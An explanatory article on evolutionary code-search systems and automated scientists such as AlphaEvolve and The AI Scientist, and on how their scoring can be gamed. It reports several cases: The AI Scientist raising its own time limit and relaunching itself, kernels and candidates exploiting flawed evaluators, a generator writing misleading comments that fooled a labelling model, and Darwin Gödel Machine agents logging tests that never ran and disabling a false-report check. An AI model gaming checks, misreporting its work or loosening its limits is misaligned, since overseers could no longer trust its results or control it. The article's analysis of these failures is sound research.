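# Unexpected behaviour in automated discovery and evolutionary code-search systems, and how to measure what the search loop adds

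## How does an automated discovery system work?

An automated discovery system is software that looks for new algorithms, mathematical objects or research findings by repeating a cycle. A large language model proposes a candidate, usually a short program. Other software runs the candidate and scores it. The system then gives the better candidates to the model and prompts it to improve on them. When the candidates are programs and the rule for choosing among them imitates natural selection, researchers call the method evolutionary code search. Automated scientists apply a similar idea to whole research projects. The model designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it and writes a paper about the result.

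Google DeepMind built FunSearch, an early evolutionary system, in 2023 and followed it with AlphaEvolve in 2025. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed The AI Scientist with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia, and first described it in *The AI Scientist* (2024). Such systems have produced results that their builders did not expect, including both valid discoveries and ways around the scoring. Telling these apart requires knowing which code the model could change.

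### The parts

The language model is one part of the system. The harness is the fixed code around it that builds prompts, runs candidates, enforces limits and stores results. The evaluator, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each candidate. The archive holds earlier candidates, some of which the harness picks as parents for new ones. The budget caps the money, tokens, evaluations or time a run can use. Tokens are the word fragments that providers count to measure a model's use. The search loop is the repeated cycle of prompting the model, scoring candidates and storing results, and the pipeline is all the parts together.

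Before the loop starts, an AlphaEvolve user writes a problem statement in ordinary language and an initial program, typically a naive one, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) explains that the user must also provide an evaluator, a function that takes a solution and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The initial program can be as simple as a line that returns a constant, but it has to run. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* rules out starting from broken code or a bare description.

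### One cycle, on twenty-six circles

Take a square with sides of length 1 and place 26 circles inside it, of any sizes, so that none overlap and the radii add up to as much as possible. If circle $i$ has its centre at $(x_i, y_i)$ and radius $r_i$, the task is to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i$$

subject to

$$\min(x_i,\ 1-x_i,\ y_i,\ 1-y_i)\ \ge\ r_i,\qquad \sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2}\ \ge\ r_i+r_j \ \text{ for } i\neq j.$$

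The first condition keeps each centre at least one radius away from every side, so the whole circle lies inside the square, and the second prevents overlaps. An easy answer is a five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1, plus one small circle in the gap between four of them. The radii in the grid add up to 2.5 and the small circle has radius $0.1(\sqrt{2}-1)$, about 0.0414, for a total of 2.5414. The best packing known before AlphaEvolve had a total of 2.6340. AlphaEvolve found one with a total of 2.6358, an improvement of less than a tenth of one percent.

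Suppose the initial program prints the grid packing. A cycle begins when the harness picks a parent from the archive. Always picking the top scorer would discard programs that contain a good idea but implement it badly. For example, a program that allows circles of different sizes but handles them clumsily may score below the grid and still be a better starting point. Under its standard settings, OpenEvolve, an unofficial open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, picks the parent from the top fifth of programs by score with probability 0.7 and from the other four fifths with probability 0.3 (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*).

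Next the harness writes the prompt. AlphaEvolve's prompt contains the parent program and several earlier programs, each with its scores, and instructions on how to phrase a change. Users can add equations, code or whole papers, and the harness can randomly vary the wording to get more varied answers. For the circles, the prompt would contain the grid program, its score of 2.5414 and perhaps another layout that scored slightly lower. In the basic design the model has no memory of previous cycles, so any information about earlier attempts has to be in the prompt.

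The model usually returns an edit to the parent program. Each edit contains the exact code to replace and the new code, although AlphaEvolve can also have the model rewrite the whole program when it is short. In this example, the model might replace the fixed grid with a routine that makes small random changes to the centres and radii and keeps every change that raises the sum. The harness applies the edit to produce a child program.

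The evaluator then runs the child, reads the 26 centres and radii, checks the conditions and returns the sum of the radii, or a failing score if the packing is illegal. Computers round decimals, so whoever writes the check has to decide how small an overlap to allow. A careless choice can allow an evaluator exploit, in which a candidate scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. When scoring takes a lot of computation, AlphaEvolve can run a cascade of tests, in which only candidates that pass the tests needing little computation go on to those needing more.

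Finally, the harness stores the child and its score in the archive, where the next cycle can use them. Novikov and colleagues describe this cycle in six lines of pseudocode.

A single archive tends to fill up with variants of whichever program scored well early. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve therefore use an island model, in which separate populations run their own cycles and occasionally exchange their best programs. Ishibashi and colleagues used five islands of at most five programs each, arranged in a ring. After every 50 completed programs, each island copied its top tenth to its neighbours. One island may keep refining the grid while another tries a few large circles with small ones in between. AlphaEvolve's archive also uses an idea from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts candidates into many kinds and keeps the best of each, so that dissimilar programs do not compete for the same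 place.

Islands do not guarantee an escape from a mediocre solution. When Ishibashi and colleagues ran OpenEvolve on the circles with gpt-5.2-codex, a coding model from OpenAI, the better of two runs ended at 2.54142. That matches the value of the grid with the extra circle to five decimal places. The search very probably settled on that layout and never left it, even after about 1,500 candidates and 40 million tokens.

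### Searching for programs that search

In the circle example, a candidate program could contain the 26 positions, compute them from a rule, or search for them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses the third approach, called search mode. Each candidate is a search procedure with a fixed time allowance, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds in that time. Each procedure starts from the best object that earlier candidates found, so the loop selects for the ability to improve on a good solution. Early in a run, this tends to favour procedures that make large, rough improvements, while later it tends to favour those that fine-tune.

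The reason for this arrangement is that a call to a language model is slow and expensive, whereas checking one packing is fast and costs almost nothing. In search mode, one call can start a computation that tries millions of packings, so ordinary numerical computation does a large share of the search.

When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a general rule, they used a different setting, generalizer mode, and scored each program on many problem sizes. A program that has only memorised a good answer for one size scores badly in this mode.

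FunSearch worked on a smaller scale than AlphaEvolve. By Novikov and colleagues' own comparison, FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 to 20 lines, needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, used millions of model samples per problem, and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language, can spend hours evaluating one candidate, uses thousands of samples, and benefits from stronger models. The 2025 version used two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a high volume of proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

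Both systems use a program for scoring, so they only work on problems whose answers a program can grade. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity, but it still relies mainly on the user's evaluation function.

### Automated scientists

No short program can measure whether a research paper is good, so The AI Scientist has a different structure. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) divides it into four phases. The system does machine learning research, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. A language model first builds an archive of research ideas, each with a rationale and an experimental plan, and discards any that a literature search shows are too close to existing work. It then runs the experiments and writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section.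 Finally, the Automated Reviewer, also built on a language model, produces five reviews and a meta-review with a decision to accept or reject the paper.

The two versions of the system run experiments differently. In the template-based version, people provide code that reproduces a training run of a popular algorithm. The model modifies this code to test its idea and works through its plan in sequence, taking notes after each experiment.

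In the template-free version, the model writes the starting script itself, and a tree search replaces the linear sequence of experiments. One script branches into several modified scripts, each of which can branch again, and the system builds on the branches that work. The search has four stages: a preliminary investigation, tuning of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the main research agenda, and ablation studies, which rerun the experiment with a component removed to see what it contributed. The best-performing script from each stage becomes the root of the next.

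Selection therefore happens during the experiment phase, much as in AlphaEvolve. The Automated Reviewer gives its verdict after the experiments end, so it does not influence them. The system also does not routinely use one finished paper as input for the next. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an archive of papers that build on one another as a future possibility for the pipeline.

### What the model may edit

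| System | What the model may change | What stays outside its edits |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One short function | The code around the function, including the scoring |
| AlphaEvolve | Code between marked comment lines | The rest of the program and the evaluation function |
| Vesper (Ishibashi and colleagues) | Any file in the agent's workspace, which includes evaluation code | The token budget, the order of steps and a separate check for exploits |
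| The AI Scientist, template-based | Experiment code that starts from a human template | The sequence of phases and the Automated Reviewer |
| The AI Scientist, template-free | Experiment code that the model wrote itself | The sequence of phases and stages, and the Automated Reviewer |

AlphaEvolve uses two special comments to mark the start and end of each editable block of code. In Novikov and colleagues' example, the evaluation function is in the same file but outside these blocks, so the model cannot rewrite it through normal edits. But the function runs the model's code every time it is called, and whatever that code returns feeds directly into the score. A candidate program can therefore exploit a weak check in the evaluation function without changing it.

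The editable part can also include a function that resembles a score. For the matrix problem described below, the editable blocks included the loss function, which the evolved algorithm minimizes as it runs. The model changed this function heavily, adding noise and new penalty terms. This was legitimate because the evaluator scored the finished algorithm by a separate measure that the model could not edit.

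Vesper, the harness that Ishibashi and colleagues built at the Japanese company NEC, replaces the single request for an edit with a coding agent, a model that can read files, run programs, look at the errors and try again before it submits anything. Each agent gets its own copy of the repository and unrestricted access to its files. Because the repository holds the evaluation code as well as the algorithm, a second agent inspects every scored candidate, and the harness bars those it flags as exploits from becoming parents.

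The line is harder to draw for The AI Scientist. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the model could modify experiment code inside a sandbox, an environment meant to contain the code's effects, with a hardcoded time limit on each execution. The same paper shows changes the model made to its own execution scripts, including the well-known edit to a time limit. The template-free version adds another difficulty because the model writes the experiment from scratch. The figures in its paper come from code that no person supplied, whereas AlphaEvolve's scores come from a function the user wrote before the run.

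### What these systems have found

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. These are defined on a grid with three positions along each of $n$ axes, where lines wrap around at the edges. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. FunSearch produced constructions that beat the previous best results, in the form of short programs that mathematicians could read.

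AlphaEvolve's most publicised result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice gives 49 for the 4 × 4 case. Saving one more multiplication matters because the new method also works on large matrices cut into blocks, where the saving compounds at every level. Novikov and colleagues note in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed but cannot be applied recursively in this way, so 48 is a record only among methods that can.

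The search that led to this result started from a standard gradient-based algorithm and went through 15 successive mutations. To score a candidate, the evaluator ran it from several random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator rounded every entry to a whole or half number, which makes the final method exact and easy to check.

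In the broadest test so far, Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it improved on the best known solution in 23 and matched it in 36, which leaves 8 where it fell short. Most of the improvements were small. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the team, told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work.

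That concession takes little away from the achievement, which is the breadth of the work. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, and the team covered fields in which none of them specialised. They also published their failures, so the 67 problems give a fairer picture than a list of successes would. They think AlphaEvolve does well where a good answer needs the right combination of standard ideas and nobody has yet put in the time to find it, but is likely the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. It can find an object that beats the record, but it generally cannot prove that no better one exists.

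### Where the systems stand in 2026

AlphaEvolve has moved from research into regular use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a post from May of that year, describes the system as a regular tool in the design of Google's next AI chips and credits it with a 20% cut in the extra data that the company's Spanner database writes to storage. These are the company's own claims, and it does not report what a simpler search with the same budget would have found. *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google Cloud opened the system to its customers in general in July, after a private preview. Customers bring their own baseline algorithm and define how to score candidates, so the quality of the evaluator now depends on many people outside Google.

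Open-source counterparts to AlphaEvolve include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks and outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9. The comparison with the open systems used matched budgets, but the comparison with AlphaEvolve could not, because only its published scores were available. On the 26-circle packing problem, Vesper reached 2.63599 in May 2026, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.6358. Ishibashi and colleagues estimate that Vesper matched AlphaEvolve after only about $38 of model use. These results come from one task, with two runs per setting.

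## What did The AI Scientist do to its time limits?

When experiments ran past their time limit, the language model inside The AI Scientist sometimes edited code to raise the limit. The developers reported this in August 2024, and nobody disputes that it happened, but there is disagreement about which code the model edited. If the limit was part of the harness, the model loosened a restriction on itself, whereas if it was in the experiment script, the model changed a file that the harness had asked it to change. The published evidence suggests that the model edited the script, although the developers do not appear to have released the records that would prove it.

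### What the developers reported

The fullest early account is a passage on safe code execution in the 2024 paper *The AI Scientist*. In the template-based version of the system, the developers let the model freely edit the human-written experiment script, and they describe four kinds of problems that followed.

In one run, the model edited the experiment script to launch itself again through a system call (a command to the operating system). The number of Python processes grew until someone had to intervene by hand. In another run, the model changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network in training, after every update step. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte of storage. In "some cases" where an experiment exceeded its time limit, the model tried to extend the limit instead of trying to speed up the experiment. It also occasionally imported Python libraries unfamiliar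 to the developers, which is a security concern because importing a library runs someone else's code.

The developers also report some good surprises, which they credit to the same lack of guardrails. They had forgotten to create a results folder in the template for studying grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. The model fixed this error in every run that produced a paper. This is limited evidence that it could fix the error reliably, because a run that failed to do so would have had nowhere to save its results and probably would not have produced a paper. Four language models turned 204 grokking ideas into 104 papers, and the developers do not say how many of the other 100 ideas failed because of the missing folder.

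The model also produced results and plots that went well beyond the templates. For one paper on diffusion models, a type of generative model, it plotted how a learned weighting changed over time, which required large changes to the code it started from.

In interpreting the edits, it matters that a time-out reached the model in much the same form as a bug. The model worked through Aider, an open-source coding assistant, and the harness ran the script after each edit. If the script crashed or took too long, the harness returned the error to Aider and asked it to fix the code, allowing up to four such attempts. Lu and colleagues later gave the time limit as 7,200 seconds, or two hours, per experiment.

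### Conflicting accounts

Sakana AI announced the system in a company post, also called *The AI Scientist*. The post's "Bloopers" section made the incidents famous. *AI Finds A Way* retold the story two years later, partly in the developers' words. The three accounts differ on important details.

| Account | Sandbox | Where the relaunch code went | What the time-limit edit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
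| Paper, August 2024 | "Minimal direct sandboxing" | The experiment file | "The code" |
| Company post, August 2024 | Suggested as a remedy | "Its own execution script" | "Its own code" |
| Retelling, August 2026 | "A controlled sandbox" | "Its own execution script" in the text, "the experiment script" in a caption | "Its own code", from 2 hours to 4 |

The retelling does not independently confirm the 2024 paper, because Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote both. It is also inconsistent about which scripts the system edited. The caption to its screenshots first describes both edits as changes to the system's "own execution scripts" and then places the relaunch command in the experiment script.

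The statements about the sandbox may be compatible. The 2024 paper says that there was little sandboxing "in the code", so the developers could still have run the whole system inside an outer container. Any such container was loose, since it did not stop the processes from multiplying or the checkpoints from filling most of a terabyte, and the developers wrote of a "lack of guardrails". The 2024 description deserves more weight because it is closer to the events, more specific and less flattering to the people who wrote it.

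Press coverage added to the confusion. Two wordings of a report by the technology site Ars Technica survive in quotations on other sites. In the version quoted on the news forum Slashdot, the system began "modifying its own code" to gain time. In the version in NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), it began "attempting to modify its own experiment code", which is closer to the paper. But the longer quotation in CIRICS's *Research AI model unexpectedly attempts to modify its own code* describes the experiment file as controlling "how the system operates", which is the role of the harness and not of the file containing the experiment.

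None of the developers' accounts reports that an experiment ran for longer than two hours. Both 2024 accounts say that the model tried to extend the limit, and the 2026 caption says only that the model changed the number.

### What the released code shows

The most careful outside analysis comes from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous commenter who compared the screenshots with the code Sakana AI released. He posted it in the comments on blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024).

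The model repeatedly edits `experiment.py`, which trains the network and records the results. A separate harness file, `perform_experiments.py`, sends the prompts, runs the edited script and handles errors. In the released version, the harness file also contains the time limit. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the model cannot edit that file and may not even see it.

The screenshot shows an edit to `experiment.py`, in lines that compare the current time with a start time stored in `og_t0`. The released harness does not measure time this way. The released experiment templates do contain timing code with the same variable name, but none of them uses it to enforce a limit. nostalgebraist therefore inferred that an earlier version of the template had contained a time limit alongside the training code, and that the model had changed it there.

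This is an inference from a fragment. The harness may have enforced the limit even then, in which case editing the script would have had no effect. Either way, the file in the screenshot is the experiment script, which the model was assigned to change. Phrases such as "its own execution script" sound more alarming than the screenshots justify.

He also looked for a rule against changing the limit and found none in the released prompts or code comments. The prompts do not mention the time limit or distinguish the experiment's code from the code of the system that runs it.

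A simpler explanation for the relaunch is that the model misread its prompt. The developers wrote that after each change "we will run the command" that starts `experiment.py`, and added in capital letters that the proposed change must use this command format. They meant that the harness would run the command and the edited script had to be compatible with it, but the instruction could also be read as saying that the change itself should run the command. The model's explanation in the screenshot fits that misreading, since it describes the added line as starting the next experiment automatically when the current one ends.

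A Python script that uses this kind of system call normally waits for the command to finish. Each copy would therefore stay open while the next one ran and started another, and the processes would accumulate without end, much as the developers described.

The screenshots matched nothing in the experiment logs that Sakana AI had released. nostalgebraist had no access to the earlier code, so he could not rule out a comment next to the timer instructing the model to leave it alone. He opened an issue on the project's GitHub page asking for clarification. The developers' later papers do not settle the matter. *AI Finds A Way* repeats the original wording without addressing his objections, and neither the main text nor the methods section of Lu and colleagues' 2026 paper in *Nature* mentions the incident. Any discussion of it would be in the supplement, to which the *Nature* paper refers readers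 for more on failure modes and dangerous experiments.

### Why the model made these edits

Mowshowitz read the incidents as a case of instrumental convergence, the hypothesised tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful means, such as money, computing power and their own survival. In his summary, the model had sought more computing time, more storage and more copies of itself in order to write a science paper.

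The incidents fit this pattern less well when examined separately than when listed together. An agent could benefit from more storage, but saving a checkpoint after every step only fills the disk. The relaunched copies ran the same script again and had to be stopped. Only the time-limit edit would have given the model something useful for the task, and the model made it after a run had already failed. The 2026 retelling calls such edits "sneaky", but in the screenshot the model wrote openly that run 2 had timed out and that the script needed a higher limit or another way to handle time-outs.

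That does not rule out resource seeking here. The model treated more time as a means to finish the experiment, but so would any programmer who raised the limit. The stronger claim, that the model was seeking resources, requires some sign that it valued computing time beyond that run. The researcher Anders Sandberg, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that much depended on how well the system understood what it was trying to do. The developers have published no measurement of this.

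Another commenter in the same discussion compared the model to a junior engineer who makes a failing test pass by raising its time limit. The engineer thinks the goal is to pass the test, when it is to show that the code works. This explanation fits the relaunch well, because the instruction was ambiguous and the model's stated reason matches the wrong meaning. It is less clear that the model misunderstood the time limit. Researchers do raise limits when an experiment needs longer, and if nobody had told the model that two hours was final, it lacked information that the developers had.

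The time-limit edit is easiest to explain as a fix for the immediate error. The model received a time-out error and a prompt to fix it, and raising the limit is a short edit that should make the error go away. Speeding up the experiment would take more work and might change the result. The same tendency explains how the model handled the missing results folder, when it also responded to an error by changing the surrounding code until the run could finish. The developers welcomed the folder repair and objected to the time-limit edit, but the error messages would not have indicated which kind of repair they wanted.

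This explanation is incomplete, since no reported error led to the relaunch or to the constant checkpoints, which look like carelessness. The evidence is also thin throughout. A model generates its explanation of an edit along with the edit, and the explanation may not describe what produced the change. Still, misreading and error repair account for the relaunch and the time-limit edit without assuming a general drive for resources, and they fit the details better than such a drive would.

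### Breaking a rule or changing a setting

The commenter who made the comparison with a junior engineer still considered the behaviour misaligned, whether a system gets past a barrier because it fully understands the situation or because it naively sees the barrier as an obstacle to a successful result. *The AI Scientist* takes a similar position, calling the time-limit edits creative but saying that bypassing an experimenter's constraints has potential implications for AI safety.

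According to nostalgebraist, this assumes that there was a barrier. He distinguished limits that are rules of the game from limits that are an ordinary part of the game, which the player may change. A stated rule is a limit that someone has told the model to leave alone, in the prompt or a code comment. An unmarked setting is a value in an editable file that nothing distinguishes from the values around it. If a model changes an unmarked setting, it has guessed wrong about what people want, and one more sentence in the prompt might correct it. Further instructions may not help when a model breaks a stated rule, because it has already disregarded one.

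The distinction matters a good deal for interpreting the model's behaviour, but much less to the computer's owner, because a full disk causes the same problems whatever the reason. A time limit is supposed to hold even when the program it applies to is faulty, and a limit in a file that the model can rewrite does not do this. It also seems fair to expect a capable assistant to suspect that a two-hour limit exists for a reason, though the retry procedure asked the model for repaired code and did not invite questions.

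The incident therefore helps show where to put limits, but it is weak evidence that the model would defy its users. The remedies are the same whatever the model's motives. The developers recommended running the system in a container, restricting its internet access to the literature search it needs, and capping its storage. The released version also keeps the timer in the harness, where the model cannot change it, whether or not it knows that the limit is fixed.

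### The missing records

The most useful records would be the version of `experiment.py` that the model received just before it edited the limit and the harness code from the same day. These would show where the limit was, whether a comment marked it as not to be changed, and whether the edit could have had any effect. They may well exist, because the developers wrote in 2024 that they stored copies of all files when the system executed them.

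The exact prompt would show whether the model had instructions about the limit. The 2024 paper prints its prompts in an appendix and Sakana AI released its code, but the screenshots seem to come from an earlier version. Aider also adds text to each prompt, so the developers' template alone does not show everything the model was given.

Complete logs of the affected runs would show whether the model tried to make its code faster before raising the time limit or raised it straight away. They would also show which model made the edits. The developers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1, but no account of the incident identifies which one it was.

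Finally, *The AI Scientist* says that the model raised its time limit "in some cases", but does not say how many. In the paper's language-modelling and grokking experiments, 352 ideas passed the novelty check and 209 got through the experiment stage. Time-outs may explain some of the 143 failures, but the paper does not report how many, or how often the model responded to a time-out by shortening the run. Without these counts, we can't tell whether raising the limit was a rare response to a time-out or a common one. The edits in the screenshots may not come from these runs.

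Sakana AI said in its 2024 announcement that it was releasing its code and full experimental results, but nostalgebraist could not find the two edits in that release. Outside reproductions cannot show what happened in Sakana AI's own runs. *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025) describes a reproduction whose patched source code, prompt files and raw logs were archived. These are the right kind of record, but they cover only that reproduction's runs.

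Researchers could at least test the behaviour in a new experiment by putting a two-hour timer back into the experiment script, giving the model tasks that take three hours, and counting how often it raises the limit. Half of the runs would include a comment saying that the model must not change the limit. If the edits mostly stopped in those runs, the model had been treating the limit as an ordinary setting, but if they continued, it was ignoring a rule. Researchers could still run this test on DeepSeek and Llama 3.1, two of the four models that the developers used in 2024, because both are open.

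## What else have these systems done that their builders did not expect?

Surprises like The AI Scientist's edit to its time limit occurred before language models existed. Researchers who evolve programs, circuits and simulated robots have shared stories of them for decades, and two papers have collected these stories.

### Two collections of anecdotes

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues (preprint 2018, journal 2020), gathers first-hand accounts from people who use artificial evolution, in which a computer varies candidates at random and keeps those that score well. In a 1994 experiment, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that walked quickly, and scored them by how fast their centre of mass moved horizontally. Evolution produced tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over. In another case, researchers evolved repairs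 for faulty software and scored each repair by comparing its output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file and produced no output, which the test accepted as a match.

The sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, came out in August 2026, again with Lehman and Clune among the co-authors. It contains 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts by the researchers, and the rest come from interviews, papers and blog posts. The collection mostly leaves out staged safety tests, in which someone sets up a situation to see whether a model will misbehave.

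More than half of the sequel's cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Only four involve a loop in which a language model proposes candidates: FunSearch, The AI Scientist, a puzzle generator and a system that looks for prompts to break other models' safeguards. The other cases are still useful because the same kinds of mistake recur across very different methods.

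### Four sources of surprise

*AI Finds A Way* groups its anecdotes into five overlapping themes. Sorting them by what has to change afterwards is more practical for someone running a search loop.

| Source | What happened | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flaw | A candidate scored well without doing the task | Tighten the check |
| Unstated constraint | A candidate did the task in a way that people did not want but had not ruled out | State the constraint and enforce it in code |
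| Harness fault | The code around the model let a candidate reach, alter or fake something that should have been out of reach | Isolate candidates and protect the records |
| Sound but unforeseen solution | A candidate did the task and broke no rule | Confirm the result independently and study it |

### Evaluator flaws

In one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a convex polygon, meaning one without dents, in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Terence Tao described the outcome in a November 2025 blog post. The team's first verifier accepted two distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place.

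This works because of the triangle inequality. If points $A$ and $B$ are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, then for any third point $P$

$$\bigl|\,|PA|-|PB|\,\bigr| \le |AB| \le \varepsilon .$$

Twelve points can form three clusters of four near the corners of a triangle, with each cluster narrower than the verifier's tolerance. Every point then has four others in a neighbouring cluster at distances the verifier accepts as equal. Anyone who plots the points can see the trick, but it does not show in the score.

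Tao's remedy was to use exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic (which tracks an upper and a lower limit for every number), and to assume the worst wherever a measurement is uncertain. The team took this approach with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. The evaluator counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. If it had checked only at separate moments, the shape could have cut through the wall between checks.

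Georgiev and colleagues report a similar leak when a condition has to hold everywhere but the verifier tests it only at sample points. For example, $\cos(2\pi x)$ equals 1 at every whole number and −1 halfway between, so it would pass a test for being positive everywhere if the verifier checked only whole numbers. They also saw the search drift towards stable but trivial solutions and, in setups that called cheap language models, exploit those models' unreliable answers.

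The best-known evaluator flaw in this field is in Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025. The system was meant to rewrite operations from PyTorch, a machine learning library, as faster CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run directly on Nvidia's graphics processors. Its 250 tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary loop that sampled four new kernels at a time and showed the language models up to five earlier correct ones, ordered from slowest to fastest. The evaluator checked that each kernel's output matched PyTorch's within a tolerance, then timed the kernel.

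Some of Sakana's fastest kernels had not passed a real correctness check. A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested kernels the company had published and helped it identify what it calls a memory exploit in the evaluation code. Sakana then made that code more robust and corrected its report.

The report does not explain the exploit in detail, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one that fits. The evaluator first runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the correct answer in a block of memory. The program releases that block without erasing it, and the kernel receives the same block for its own output. If the kernel does nothing, the evaluator reads the old answer and marks it correct, and the measured speedup is enormous because doing nothing takes almost no time. The lab also lists other ways around the task, such as calling an existing library routine, or writing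 a CUDA kernel and never running it.

Sakana's two accounts of the exploit differ in emphasis. The corrected report says that it occurred "in a small percentage of cases". *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's public statement, which says "in a number of cases". Sakana gives no count with either phrase, though its archive holds 30,615 kernels.

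The corrected report gives a median speedup of 1.34 over standard PyTorch across all 250 tasks. It still claims speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix. That speedup could well be real, because multiplying by a diagonal matrix only means scaling each row, which avoids nearly all the work of a full matrix multiplication. But Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. A speedup in that range could therefore come from a legitimate shortcut or an exploit, and someone has to read the kernel to find out which. The follow-up paper also introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench.

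An exploit can also begin as an ordinary mistake. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache and reuses them for each new token it writes. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that decide which tokens to drop from this cache. At their strictest setting, a rule has to discard 88% of the cache, leaving about 490 of 4,096 tokens. The evaluator measured how well a model did on RULER, a set of long-prompt tasks, using only the part of the cache that the rule had kept.

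One mutation left out `[-k:]`, the Python slice that keeps only the last $k$ entries of a list. The rule then returned every position in the prompt, so nothing was dropped and the score was artificially high. In response, Poudel and colleagues added a check that runs before scoring. A rule that picks individual tokens must return exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the prompt. The evaluator marks any other output as invalid instead of giving it a low score. The check is looser for rules that keep whole chunks of tokens, because rounding to whole chunks makes an exact count impossible.

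The missing slice looks like a typing error, and nothing in the incident suggests that the model was trying to get round the limit. A random mistake and an evaluator that rewarded it were enough to produce this behaviour.

When the evaluator is a language model, text in the candidate it is judging can mislead it. *AI Finds A Way* describes ACES, a system that generates Python puzzles calling for different combinations of ten programming skills. One model writes a puzzle for a requested combination, and after the code passes a correctness check, another model reads it and labels the skills it requires. The label determines where the puzzle goes in the archive. During an ablation in which the archive started with only three puzzles, the researchers found that the first model was writing simple, unrelated code and adding comments above it that claimed it used the requested skills. The labelling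 model repeated those claims, and the archive filled up with puzzles that only appeared to be diverse. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments from the code shown to the labelling model.

*AI Finds A Way* describes this as lying. It is at least as plausible that the model was restating the prompt, which had asked for those skills, since models often repeat a request in a comment. Either way, the archive kept puzzles because of claims in the comments.

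The same collection describes Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that make a target model give unsafe answers. The score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer was unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier rated safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not produce unsafe answers. The team replaced the score with a judge that compares answers with each other, which was more robust.

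### Faults in the harness

FunSearch's model could not edit the scoring code, but the harness had to run the model's function, which could affect other parts of the program. Alex Novikov, who worked on both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, told *AI Finds A Way* about a case in which the evaluator compared a function's output with a stored correct answer. One candidate found the answer in memory and changed it to something easier to match. Other candidates altered their input arguments or the program's global variables. Novikov does not say how the team caught these candidates or what it changed in response. A standard defence is to run each candidate in a separate process that never holds the answer and can return only plain data.

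Some other exploits on Novikov's list belong with the evaluator flaws, because a better check would have stopped them without any extra isolation. Some functions returned complex numbers to scoring code written for real numbers. A test based on a sum of squares works only if no square is negative, but the square of the imaginary unit is −1. Other functions returned vectors with identical entries, which triggered special cases in the scoring.

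In the cache-eviction project, the harness also let mutations change code that was supposed to be locked. The harness has to reject edits outside the permitted lines, or restore the original lines before each evaluation, because a comment or an instruction in the prompt cannot lock code.

False records are another kind of harness fault. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, searches over coding agents. Each agent proposes changes to its own code, and the system scores the new version on programming tasks. Some agents logged that they had run tests and that the tests had passed, when no test had run. These logs became part of the model's later input, so subsequent steps treated the invented results as real. The researchers noticed this in the logs and made reducing false reports a goal, measured by an automatic check. Some versions improved,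 but at least one scored well by disabling the signals the check relied on.

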